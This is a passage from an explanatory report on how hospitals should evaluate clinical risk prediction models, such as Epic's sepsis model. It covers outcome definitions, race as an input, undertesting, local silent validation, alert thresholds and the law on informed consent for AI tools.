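The researchers trained the model on Sepsis-3, a definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. In the records, an order for a blood culture or antibiotics counts as suspected infection. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, combines signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as fever and a fast pulse, with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for counting cases, requires a blood culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. The table gives results for the same 198,494 visits. The last two columns use thresholds chosen to balance missed patients against false alerts.

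| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A developer could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for this model, depending on the definition of sepsis. The definition with the best AUROC did not have the best positive predictive value, partly because sepsis was rarest under SEP-1. The choice of definition also changed which patients counted as having sepsis. Among emergency department patients who were not admitted to the same hospital, 374 met the Sepsis-3 definition and only 6 met the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

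Even under the sepsis definition it was trained to predict, the model would have sent many false alerts. At the balanced threshold, its sensitivity was 82.4%, but it flagged about a fifth of all visits, so staff would have had to assess nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis.

Warning times also need careful interpretation. For Sepsis-3, the warning time is how long before a clinician orders a culture or antibiotics the model gives its alert. For a quarter of patients it was less than an hour. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose at the same time, so part of that fall may reflect a change in which patients the comparison included. The AUROC fell much less when they counted only scores from before the first order for cultures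 or antibiotics. Even so, a hospital should ask how much of a model's accuracy comes from signs that a doctor is already worried.

### Race as an input

Developers also choose which facts about a patient the model may use, and the most disputed of these is race. Several widely used calculators have included it, such as the formula that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports that the formula raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. American patients can usually start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their result falls to 20. A Black patient's unadjusted result of 18 would have been reported as about 21, so she would have had to wait until her kidneys got worse before her waiting time could start. In 2021 a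 task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race, and many laboratories have adopted it.

Removing race from a model can also do harm. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) describes the concern that leaving it out makes predictions less accurate for everyone, especially minority patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines a model that predicts colorectal cancer partly from family history. Family history was recorded less reliably for some racial groups than for others, and a blank history is poor evidence of low risk if nobody asked the patient about her family. Adjusting for race improved the model's predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group.

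The kidney formula used race as a guess about biology, which delayed treatment. The cancer model used race to correct for a known weakness in the data, which brought more Black patients to attention. Developers therefore need to explain what race stands for in their model and whether it raises or lowers patients' scores. Leaving race out of a model with a badly chosen outcome achieves little, as the cost model showed, and adding it to that model would only help predict unequal spending more accurately.

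Deleting the race field may not remove information about race from a model's data. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) cites a study in which neural networks identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, and nobody has explained how they did it. Ordinary hospital records may not reveal race so readily, but insurance type and home address still give some information about it.

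### Patients with thin records

People who get less care have less in their medical records, which can make them look healthy. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of readmission within 30 days, and its strongest predictors were the numbers of recent hospital and emergency visits. Someone who stayed away because she had no insurance or transport would have few visits and so a lower risk score.

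Missing tests cause a similar problem. In the pneumonia data, patients without a result for blood urea, a measure of kidney function, usually had a zero instead, and the model treated zero as a sign of lower risk. This makes sense if a doctor decided the patient was well enough to skip the test, but it doesn't if the patient was never properly examined.

Undertesting can also distort the outcome. Chang and Sjoding (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that developers often count untested patients as not having the disease. Suppose two groups of 100 patients have the same measurements, and 20 patients in each group have sepsis. Doctors find 18 cases in the first group but only 12 in the second, because they order fewer tests for it. A model that cannot tell the groups apart would predict a risk of 15% for everyone, which is too low for both groups. A hospital that checked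 the model against its own records would conclude that the model overestimates risk in the second group. If the hospital adjusted the model to match those records, it would lower the second group's predicted risk to 12%, even further below the true 20%.

For this reason, good results within each racial group are only partly reassuring. In the Mass General Brigham data, the sepsis model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. But only 2.1% of Black patients' visits met the Sepsis-3 criteria, compared with 3.3% of White patients' visits. Black patients may have been younger or less ill, or doctors may have looked for infection in them less often. The AUROC does not show which of these explanations apply.

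### When the risk is wrong for one group

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for some of the people it scores. For example, if a model gives 1,000 surgical patients a 10% risk of a serious complication and 100 of them have one, its predictions match the overall rate. But if 80 of the complications occurred among the 900 patients from the majority group and 20 among the 100 from a minority, the minority patients' risk was 20%, twice what their surgeons told them.

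Ahmed describes how such errors affect patients. If the model underestimates their risk, they may agree to an operation without understanding its dangers, and staff may not watch them closely enough afterwards. If it overestimates their risk, a surgeon may talk them out of an operation that would have helped. Neither the surgeon nor the patient is likely to know that the estimate is less reliable for this group. Because the group is small, these errors barely change the model's overall results.

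Evidence that this has harmed surgical patients is still limited. Ahmed's largest example compared four models of readmission after bowel cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. Their AUROCs and error rates differed between racial groups, but they passed a common fairness test comparing Black patients with White patients and failed it only for a mixed "Other" category, which made up less than 6% of patients. The study did not establish whether predicted risks matched observed risks within each group, which a patient deciding about surgery needs to know.

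Developers cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. If complications are more common in one group than in another, no imperfect model can be well calibrated in both groups and also have the same rates of missed patients and false alerts in both. One method equalises an error rate by deliberately making predictions worse for the group the model serves better, which is hard to defend in medicine. Ahmed argues that when the unfairness comes from the data or the chosen outcome, developers should usually fix those instead of adjusting the scores. Changing the outcome that the cost model predicted removed most of its measured bias, which supports this view.

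### Questions to ask a developer

A hospital committee can find many of these problems before it buys a model, without seeing the model's code.

| Question | An answer that should worry the committee |
|---|---|
| Which recorded event does the model predict, and who records it? | "It predicts risk." The cost model's users could have said this too. |
| Which decision is the score for, and would a perfect prediction of this event settle it? | "Customers use it for all sorts of things." |
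| Which patients in your data did well because they received intensive treatment? | "That isn't a problem, because the AUROC is above 0.85." |
| Which conditions lower a patient's score, and have clinicians reviewed them? | "The model is too complex to say." |
| Which definition of the disease did you use, and what happens under the others? | A single impressive AUROC with no definition attached. |
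| How well does the model do before a clinician orders any tests or treatment? | "We measure everything up to the diagnosis." |
| What does the model do with a test that nobody ordered? | "We treat it as normal." |
| Do predicted and observed risks agree within each group, and could undertesting have distorted the observed ones? | "We removed race, so the model can't be biased." |

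## Testing the model in the hospital that will use it

Even if a developer answers these questions well, its evidence comes from other hospitals' patients. Local validation means testing a model on the patients of the hospital that will use it. The Epic Sepsis Model shows why this is needed. Outside researchers have tested it in many hospitals, with results ranging from no better than guessing to very good. Epic Systems, which sells the record system the model runs in, released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022.

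### Version 1

Version 1 of the sepsis model is a logistic regression that Epic fitted to records from three health systems. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where a score of 6 or higher triggered an alert. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. The model set off alerts for 18% of inpatients and still missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from NHLBI, the US government institute that supported the research.

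The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI). NHLBI's summary wrongly describes 0.63 as "63% effective", since guessing alone would score 0.5.

Clinicians also learned little from the alerts. Of the 2,552 septic patients, only 183 set off an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts on 6,971 stays, or 38 for each patient they might have treated sooner. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway. It also reports that if clinicians had reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would have made 109 assessments to find one patient who became septic within four hours.

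Epic disputed the study, partly over how to define sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told IHPI that Epic's analysis was not wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), examined when the model was right. It calculated the model's accuracy across 77,582 hospital stays three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

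| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the orders go into the record and the score rises. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability therefore came from the clinicians' own suspicions. When Kamran and colleagues removed the scores that followed those orders, the model performed no better than chance.

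Some of that drop occurs because a record contains less information early in a stay. To measure this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it also depended on the orders.

The model did poorly in Texas too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits in Houston, where most patients were Hispanic or Black. The model flagged 14.7% of septic patients in the six hours before onset. Among septic patients who set off an alert at some point, half did so only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The study also simulated a random alert, which found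 almost no septic patients but had a specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it did not flag) of 95.5%, as good as the model's 95.3%. When an outcome is rare, any alert that seldom goes off will have a high specificity, so that figure alone is little evidence that a vendor's model works.

Version 1's accuracy differed even among hospitals in the same group. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, and these hospitals have the most to gain from a good warning.

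### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Each health system can retrain it on its own past patients, as Mass General Brigham did. Researchers call this localisation.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covered 227,091 visits by adults to the emergency departments and wards of four US health systems, each of which had localised the model and just begun to use it. To compare the four, the researchers found the score in each system that would flag 60% of the septic patients.

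| Health system | Visits | AUROC | Score that flags 60% of septic patients | Positive predictive value at that score | Median warning before clinicians acted | Septic visits left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours | 9.8% |
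| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 in every system and at every threshold. Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%.

But the same score meant different things at different hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would flag fewer than 60% of its septic patients, perhaps far fewer. If Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would flag more than 60% of its septic patients but send more false alerts.

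The AUROC varied partly because the hospitals had different mixes of patients. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. People arrive in an emergency department with anything from a sprained ankle to septic shock, so ranking them by risk is fairly easy. Patients on a ward are all ill, and their sepsis is harder to predict. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern in New England, where the AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A nurse on a cancer ward therefore learns little from an AUROC calculated mostly from emergency visits.

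Version 2 seems to depend much less than version 1 on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Median warning times before those orders ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, but they cover only the patients the model flagged in time. The other 40% of septic patients got no warning. In Oregon, the warning came no earlier than those orders for at least a quarter of the septic patients the model flagged.

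The last column of the table matters more than it may appear to. In the first hour, version 2 is unreliable for patients who have no complete blood count, so Epic advises discarding those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30.1% of all septic visits at Michigan. The model found 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of all Michigan's septic patients if those left out are counted as missed. The same calculation for Emory gives 54%, a smaller drop. Many of the patients left out were probably so ill on arrival that no one needed an alert, but a hospital that can't get blood counts back quickly should expect the model to give no alert for many of its sickest patients.

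The researchers also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no group for which the model did much better or worse than that pattern predicted. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the audit compared AUROCs and typical scores, which can look fine for a group even if the model often misses its septic patients at the threshold in use.

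The model was already sending alerts during the test, which could have inflated its accuracy. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which relies partly on clinicians' orders, so an alert that prompts those orders makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. They point out that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived, and that version 1 had already been sending alerts, so the effect was probably small.

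Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 of its model in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were using version 1. Three months earlier, according to Dutta and colleagues, Epic's figures had been 78 organisations on version 2 and 125 on version 1. Hospitals are switching, but four years after the first Michigan study, more organisations were still using the older version than the newer one.

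### One model, three AUROCs

All four systems in that study had localised version 2, but the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston tested the general version, which Epic supplies before any local retraining. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 emergency visits and admissions over 11 weeks in 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

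In every 1,000 of these visits, 33 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged about 20 of them and missed 13. It also flagged about 120 patients who did not develop sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one. For the septic patients it flagged, the median warning was two hours.

The same model, tested on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.86 when the researchers scored each visit once, 0.62 when they scored every prediction, and 0.53 when they also muted repeat alerts.

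To score each visit once, Tuttle and colleagues took a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and everyone else's highest score from the whole visit. Most published tests do something similar, but clinicians on a ward can't, because they don't know in advance who will become septic or when. This method also undercounts false alerts. If a patient sets off an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alert falls outside the eight hours and isn't counted. A patient who sets off ten false alerts counts only once. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to give false alerts about them.

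The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Starting two hours after each patient arrived, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They repeated this every hour, calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay, and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. By the second day, most people with minor complaints had gone home, and the model had to distinguish patients who were about to become septic from others who were also ill. The average AUROC was 0.62. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means about 24 false alerts for each true one.

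Other researchers who scored every prediction got better results. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours. Localisation may explain some of the difference. The Tufts method may explain some too, because it compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so a model can't raise its score by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most likely.

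Hospitals often mute repeat alerts so that staff do not get the same warning every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. For example, a patient might set off an alert at 10:00, have a nurse find nothing wrong, and develop sepsis at 18:30. The 10:00 alert came too early to count as correct. The model may have correctly predicted sepsis at 14:00 and 16:00, but staff would have received no alert until 18:00. Patients who later develop sepsis often have high scores early on, so muting tends to block later alerts for the patients who most need them.

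Wong and colleagues also simulated muting alerts for eight hours. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Before choosing a rule, a hospital can test other options on its own data, such as a shorter mute or one that ends early if the score rises sharply.

The AUROC a hospital should care about depends on how it will use the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, scoring each visit once is reasonable, though the time windows should be the same for septic and non-septic patients. If each high score pages a nurse, the hospital needs figures calculated across all predictions, with its own muting rule applied.

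### Epic's other models

Epic's other risk models have also tended to do worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), in the Journal of General Internal Medicine, pooled 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the average AUROCs:

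| Epic model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (transfer to intensive care or death on the ward) | 0.79 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The averages were lower than the figures Epic reported. For sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, they fell below the range Epic gave as plausible.

Epic replied that the studies mostly tested its first-generation models, that its current sepsis model had since done well in the four-system study, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise models locally. The first point is fair. The researchers searched for studies published up to August 2025, so they could not have included Wong and colleagues' results. But more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 that month, and the average of 0.65 was the relevant figure for them.

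A hospital should also ask whether a new model beats a simpler score. *Epic deterioration index falls short*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a 2024 comparison in which Epic's Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.808. The National Early Warning Score, a short points system based on vital signs, had 0.831, and eCART, the Chicago model described earlier, had 0.895. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, however, found that Epic's index did better than the National Early Warning Score. A hospital can't tell from these studies which of the two would do better on its own patients, but it can run both and compare the results.

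### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the model scores current patients but nobody caring for them sees the results. This is better than testing on old records, because the model has to work with data as they arrive, including late laboratory results and blank fields. It is also better than testing a model that already sends alerts, because those alerts can change what clinicians do. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 this way before their health system considered using it. Researchers did not ask patients in these studies for permission, because review boards judged the risk minimal.

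A hospital that already relies on an older model may find a fully silent test difficult. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the four health systems depended on the alerts. Such a hospital can leave the old model on and run the new one silently beside it, though the old alerts will influence which patients get cultures and antibiotics.

For each septic patient, the hospital should record when the score first passed the threshold and when a clinician first ordered a culture, antibiotics or a lactate test. It can then count the patients whom the model flagged before a clinician ordered any of these. This count is a better measure of the model's usefulness than the AUROC. It is only an estimate, because a doctor may suspect sepsis well before she orders anything, or may order a lactate test for some other reason.

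Because Sepsis-3 depends on clinicians' orders, the test cannot detect patients whom both the model and the clinicians missed. Doctors can look for these patients by reading the charts of a sample of those who died or went to intensive care without being flagged. Reading charts also catches errors in the software that labels patients as septic. Dutta and colleagues checked their software against 35 randomly chosen records.

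### Choosing a threshold

A good AUROC does not guarantee a useful threshold. Epic's model for opioid problems had an AUROC of 0.815 in three large health systems, but it flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who went on to overdose or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder, a sensitivity of 8%.

Staff time limits how low the threshold can be set. The Tufts hospitals had about 415 visits a day, and at a threshold of 25 the model would have flagged about 58 patients a day, 8 of them septic. If a nurse needed 15 minutes to assess each flagged patient, the assessments would take more than 14 hours of nursing time a day, even without repeat alerts. If the hospitals could spare only eight hours, they would have to raise the threshold until the model flagged about 32 patients a day, and it would miss more patients with sepsis.

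The hospital also has to decide how many false alerts it would accept to find one septic patient. Decision curve analysis, which Dutta and colleagues used, turns this judgement into a calculation:

net benefit = (septic patients flagged − w × false alerts) / all patients

Here w is the harm of one false alert divided by the benefit of flagging one septic patient. A hospital that would accept 20 false alerts to find one septic patient sets w at 1/20. With the Tufts figures, its net benefit per 1,000 visits is 20 − 120/20 = 14, which is as good as finding 14 septic patients with no false alerts. A hospital that would accept only five false alerts sets w at 1/5 and gets 20 − 120/5 = −4, so it would do better with no alerts.

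If staff assessed all 1,000 patients instead of only those the model flagged, they would also find the 13 septic patients it missed, but they would make about 850 more needless assessments, or 65 for each extra septic patient found. A hospital that thought this worthwhile should assess everyone. A threshold of 25 therefore makes sense only for a hospital that would accept between 6 and 65 false alerts for each septic patient found.

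Even this favours the model, because it assumes that every flagged septic patient benefits. If clinicians already suspected sepsis in half of them, only 10 of the 20 alerts would be useful, and the lower limit would rise from 6 false alerts to 12. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 had a net benefit only when they gave false alerts fairly little weight. At every threshold, no more than half the patients it flagged had sepsis.

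One threshold may not suit the whole hospital. In the New England data, the threshold that best balanced missed patients against false alerts was 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest that nurses and doctors might need different thresholds too. A nurse who can quickly recheck a patient's vital signs can tolerate more false alerts than a doctor who must stop other work and come to the ward.

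### Checking subgroups

The Tufts results by age show why a hospital should look at how many septic patients the model misses in each group, as well as the AUROC.

| Age | Septic patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of non-septic patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 1% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 9% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 32% |

The model had its highest AUROC among the youngest patients, but at the threshold of 25 it missed about two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. Young patients tend to get low scores, so even those with sepsis may not reach 25. Among patients over 69, the model found a larger share of sepsis cases but also flagged almost a third of patients without sepsis. A lower threshold for young patients would find more of their sepsis cases with little downside, since so few of them get false alerts now.

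Differences by race at Tufts were smaller. Sensitivity was 63% for White patients, 60% for Black patients and 59% for Asian patients. But only 77 Black patients and 93 Asian patients had sepsis, so chance could hide a real gap of ten percentage points or more. A hospital needs roughly 370 septic patients in a group to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points. Tufts saw about one septic Black patient a day, so it would need a silent run of about a year.

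Small hospitals have a harder time testing a model because they have fewer cases. The two smallest hospitals in the New England study together had only 102 visits by patients with sepsis in more than five months. Hospitals of that size could pool their results with those of similar hospitals, or at least disclose that they do not know how well the model works for their smaller groups of patients.

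### Deciding in advance what would stop the launch

By the end of a silent run, a hospital may have paid for the model, trained its staff and announced a start date. In the Tufts study, the same data gave AUROCs of 0.86, 0.62 and 0.53, so people who want to go ahead could easily find a figure to support them. A hospital can guard against this by writing down, before anyone sees the results, which figures will decide whether it uses the model and how good they must be.

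*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, a 2016 study, describes a model designed to find 80% of septic patients within an hour of their arrival in the emergency department, with no more than 15 false alerts a day. When the researchers tested it on 93,733 later visits, it found 76.4% and raised about ten false alerts a day. Because they had stated their targets, readers can see that the model met the one for false alerts and narrowly missed the one for detection.

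A hospital could make it a rule not to switch on a sepsis model unless the model flags at least half of septic patients before clinicians order the first test or treatment, without producing more alerts than staff can handle. Version 1 flagged 20% at Michigan, so it would have failed. The rule should also specify which patients to count. If it required only that the model flag half of septic patients before they met the definition of sepsis, version 2 at Michigan, with a threshold of 14, would pass with 60% or fail with 42%, depending on whether the hospital included patients who became septic before they had a blood count.

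If the model fails, the hospital can retrain it on local patients, use it only in the emergency department, or change the threshold and the muting rule. It should then test the new version on patients who arrived after the first test, because a threshold chosen to suit one set of records will almost always perform better on those records than on later patients.

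## Deciding whether patients must be told or asked

Once a model has passed its local tests, the hospital starts using it to score current patients. Former patients whose records helped build the model risked their privacy, but current patients have more at stake because a score can change what their doctors do. The hospital can say nothing about the model, tell patients about it, or seek informed consent, which means permission from a patient who knows what matters to the decision and is free to refuse. Most American adults want to know when doctors and hospitals use AI, but nearly half cannot say whether it has been used in their own care, according to a Pew survey that Mukherjee (2026) describes in *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*.

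### What informed consent law requires

American courts developed informed consent for operations and other treatments that can injure people. A doctor who proposes a treatment must tell the patient about its material risks and its alternatives, including no treatment. The states are split fairly evenly over what counts as material.

Under the reasonable-physician standard, doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same situation. Because this depends on professional custom, a doctor who does not mention a risk model meets the standard if doctors do not usually mention them.

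Under the reasonable-patient standard, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding whether to go ahead. In the leading case, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not mentioned that a back operation carried a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and a federal appeals court ordered a new trial. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), but also required British doctors to disclose any risk that they know, or should know, would matter to the particular patient.

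Under either American standard, a patient who sues over an undisclosed risk generally also has to show that the risk came about and injured her, and that a reasonable patient who knew of it would have refused the treatment.

### Why a risk score fits the doctrine badly

A risk score can harm a patient only through what someone does, or fails to do, after seeing it. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a doctor to examine a patient and recommend an antibiotic, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. The doctor should have mentioned the risk of allergy whether or not a model was involved. To win a claim that the doctor should also have disclosed the model, the patient would have to show that a reasonable person would have refused the antibiotic on learning that software had prompted the examination. Few juries would believe that, since the doctor recommended the antibiotic after examining the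 patient.

Doctors have never had to tell patients everything that shaped their thinking, such as a textbook or a colleague's opinion. Mello, Char and Xu (2025) observe in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that patients seldom hear about automatic electrocardiogram readers or simple risk classifiers either, although these affect treatment.

Better disclosure rules for treatment also would not help patients whom a model misses, because the duty to inform arises when a doctor proposes something, and nobody proposes anything to these patients. If the alerts had been live in the Tufts test, consent law might have led doctors to discuss treatment with the septic patients the model flagged, but it would have done nothing for those who were missed, who had more reason to care how the model worked.

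### Is the model's role a material fact?

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), I. Glenn Cohen applied American consent law to these tools. In his main example, a doctor recommends removing a patient's prostate instead of monitoring the cancer, relying on software that analysed the patient's record without telling the patient about it. Cohen compares this with other things patients have complained of not being told, such as a surgeon's inexperience or financial interests. He concludes that courts would generally not hold the doctor liable.

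Cohen sees a stronger case for disclosure when the patient asks, when the model is unusually opaque, when it has an outsized role in the decision, or when its purpose is to cut costs rather than improve care. These exceptions could matter a great deal for risk models. For example, a hospital that uses a readmission score mainly to avoid financial penalties comes close to meeting the last condition. Cohen's conclusion is a prediction about existing doctrine, and he considers separately whether that doctrine is right.

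Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* that the *Canterbury* test already covers AI. Courts have treated the replacement of one surgeon by another, a trainee's involvement, and a hospital's decision to send a scan elsewhere for reading as relevant to consent. Rodriguez reasons that patients are equally entitled to know that software helped to make a judgement. He proposes that doctors acknowledge AI once it plays a meaningful part in diagnosis or treatment, but would not give patients a veto or require a technical explanation.

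The comparison with substitute surgeons works best where software replaces a person. If a model sorts scans and no radiologist looks closely at those it ranks as normal, the patient does not get the careful reading she assumed a radiologist would give. The comparison is weaker when a nurse responds to a sepsis alert by examining the patient, because the nurse still makes the assessment herself. But doctors may not know which of these describes their own ward, because a score can influence them without their noticing.

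Mello, Char and Xu approach materiality through surveys, which suggest that many patients would think differently about care if they knew AI had guided it. The surveys are evidence, but they don't settle the legal question. The *Canterbury* test concerns information that bears on a patient's choice, and a patient may want to know about a model and still make the same choice.

### Grading the duty by risk

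Few writers want doctors to treat all models alike. Mello, Char and Xu tie disclosure to how much harm a tool could do and whether patients can act on the information. Under this rule, hospitals need not tell patients about every program they use. But hospitals partly control whether patients can act. A hospital that offers no opt-out, no second opinion and nobody to ask would owe less disclosure than one that offers a choice. A fairer rule would depend on what patients could do if the hospital made reasonable arrangements.

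Susannah Rose of Vanderbilt University and Devora Shapiro of Ohio University published a more detailed scheme in 2024 that sorts tools by whether they need formal consent, only notice or neither. Kusterbeck, writing for Relias Media, summarises the factors they consider: how independently the tool acts, whether it changes the care plan, how much clinical risk it brings, and how much work consent would create. A tool that makes decisions by itself calls for consent, while one that only gives clinicians information resembles the decision support they already use. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* adds departure from standard practice and the degree of patient interaction.

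These factors can conflict. A sepsis model has little independence, which suggests notice at most, but a mistake about sepsis can kill, which suggests consent. The scheme has no rule for weighing them. Rose also told Kusterbeck that patients may not need notice if nothing changes in their care, but when a model misses a patient, the harm is that their care does not change.

Kenneth Iserson, an emergency physician at the University of Arizona, told Kusterbeck that patients need to know whenever AI plays a part in clinical decisions, including triage, but that the general consent form for treatment can usually cover it. Adding a sentence about AI to that form takes little effort and reaches everyone who signs. The sentence is also easy to ignore, since people sign the form along with many others while they are ill or worried. It is notice rather than a request for consent, because a patient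 cannot strike it out and still expect admission on the same terms.

### The case against a duty to disclose

Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024) that doctors have no duty to tell patients when they use a decision-support model. He considers arguments for disclosure based on risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy, and finds none of them convincing.

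Of his replies, the one to the argument from risk is the most useful to a hospital. He accepts that models can fail in new hospitals and be unfair to some groups. But he argues that if a model is dangerous enough to need a warning, doctors should use it only in a very narrow role or not at all. Asking patients to accept the danger shifts responsibility to them from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could reduce that danger. Disclosure could then protect a bad tool, because a hospital could cite a patient's agreement after the tool harmed her.

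The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed most septic patients at Michigan, supports his argument. Telling those patients about the model would not have identified any more cases. The hospital needed to test the model and then fix it or switch it off.

However, Hatherley's remedy depends on hospitals checking their models, and many check only some of them. Notice gives patients, researchers and reporters a chance to ask about the rest. His objection also has more force against consent than against notice, because a signed form can look like acceptance of a risk, while a leaflet that names a model and whoever is responsible for it does not shift responsibility to the patient.

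Hatherley also objects to a double standard, since nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own unconscious biases. He adds that experts often distrust algorithms, so doctors may be more likely to act on their own biases than on a model's. But a patient can ask for another doctor, whereas in most hospitals the same model will score her whoever treats her. Hospitals can also measure a model's errors by patient group much more easily than a doctor's.

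On rights, Hatherley disputes the view of the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm that patients may refuse any use of AI in their diagnosis because they may have rational concerns about its effects on society, such as monopoly. He replies that patients could then refuse anything that raises rational social concerns, including managed care, the American system in which insurers control which treatments they pay for. This is a good objection to an unlimited right to refuse. It is a weaker objection to telling patients that AI is being used, which they may value knowing even if they cannot opt out.

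### Respect and trust

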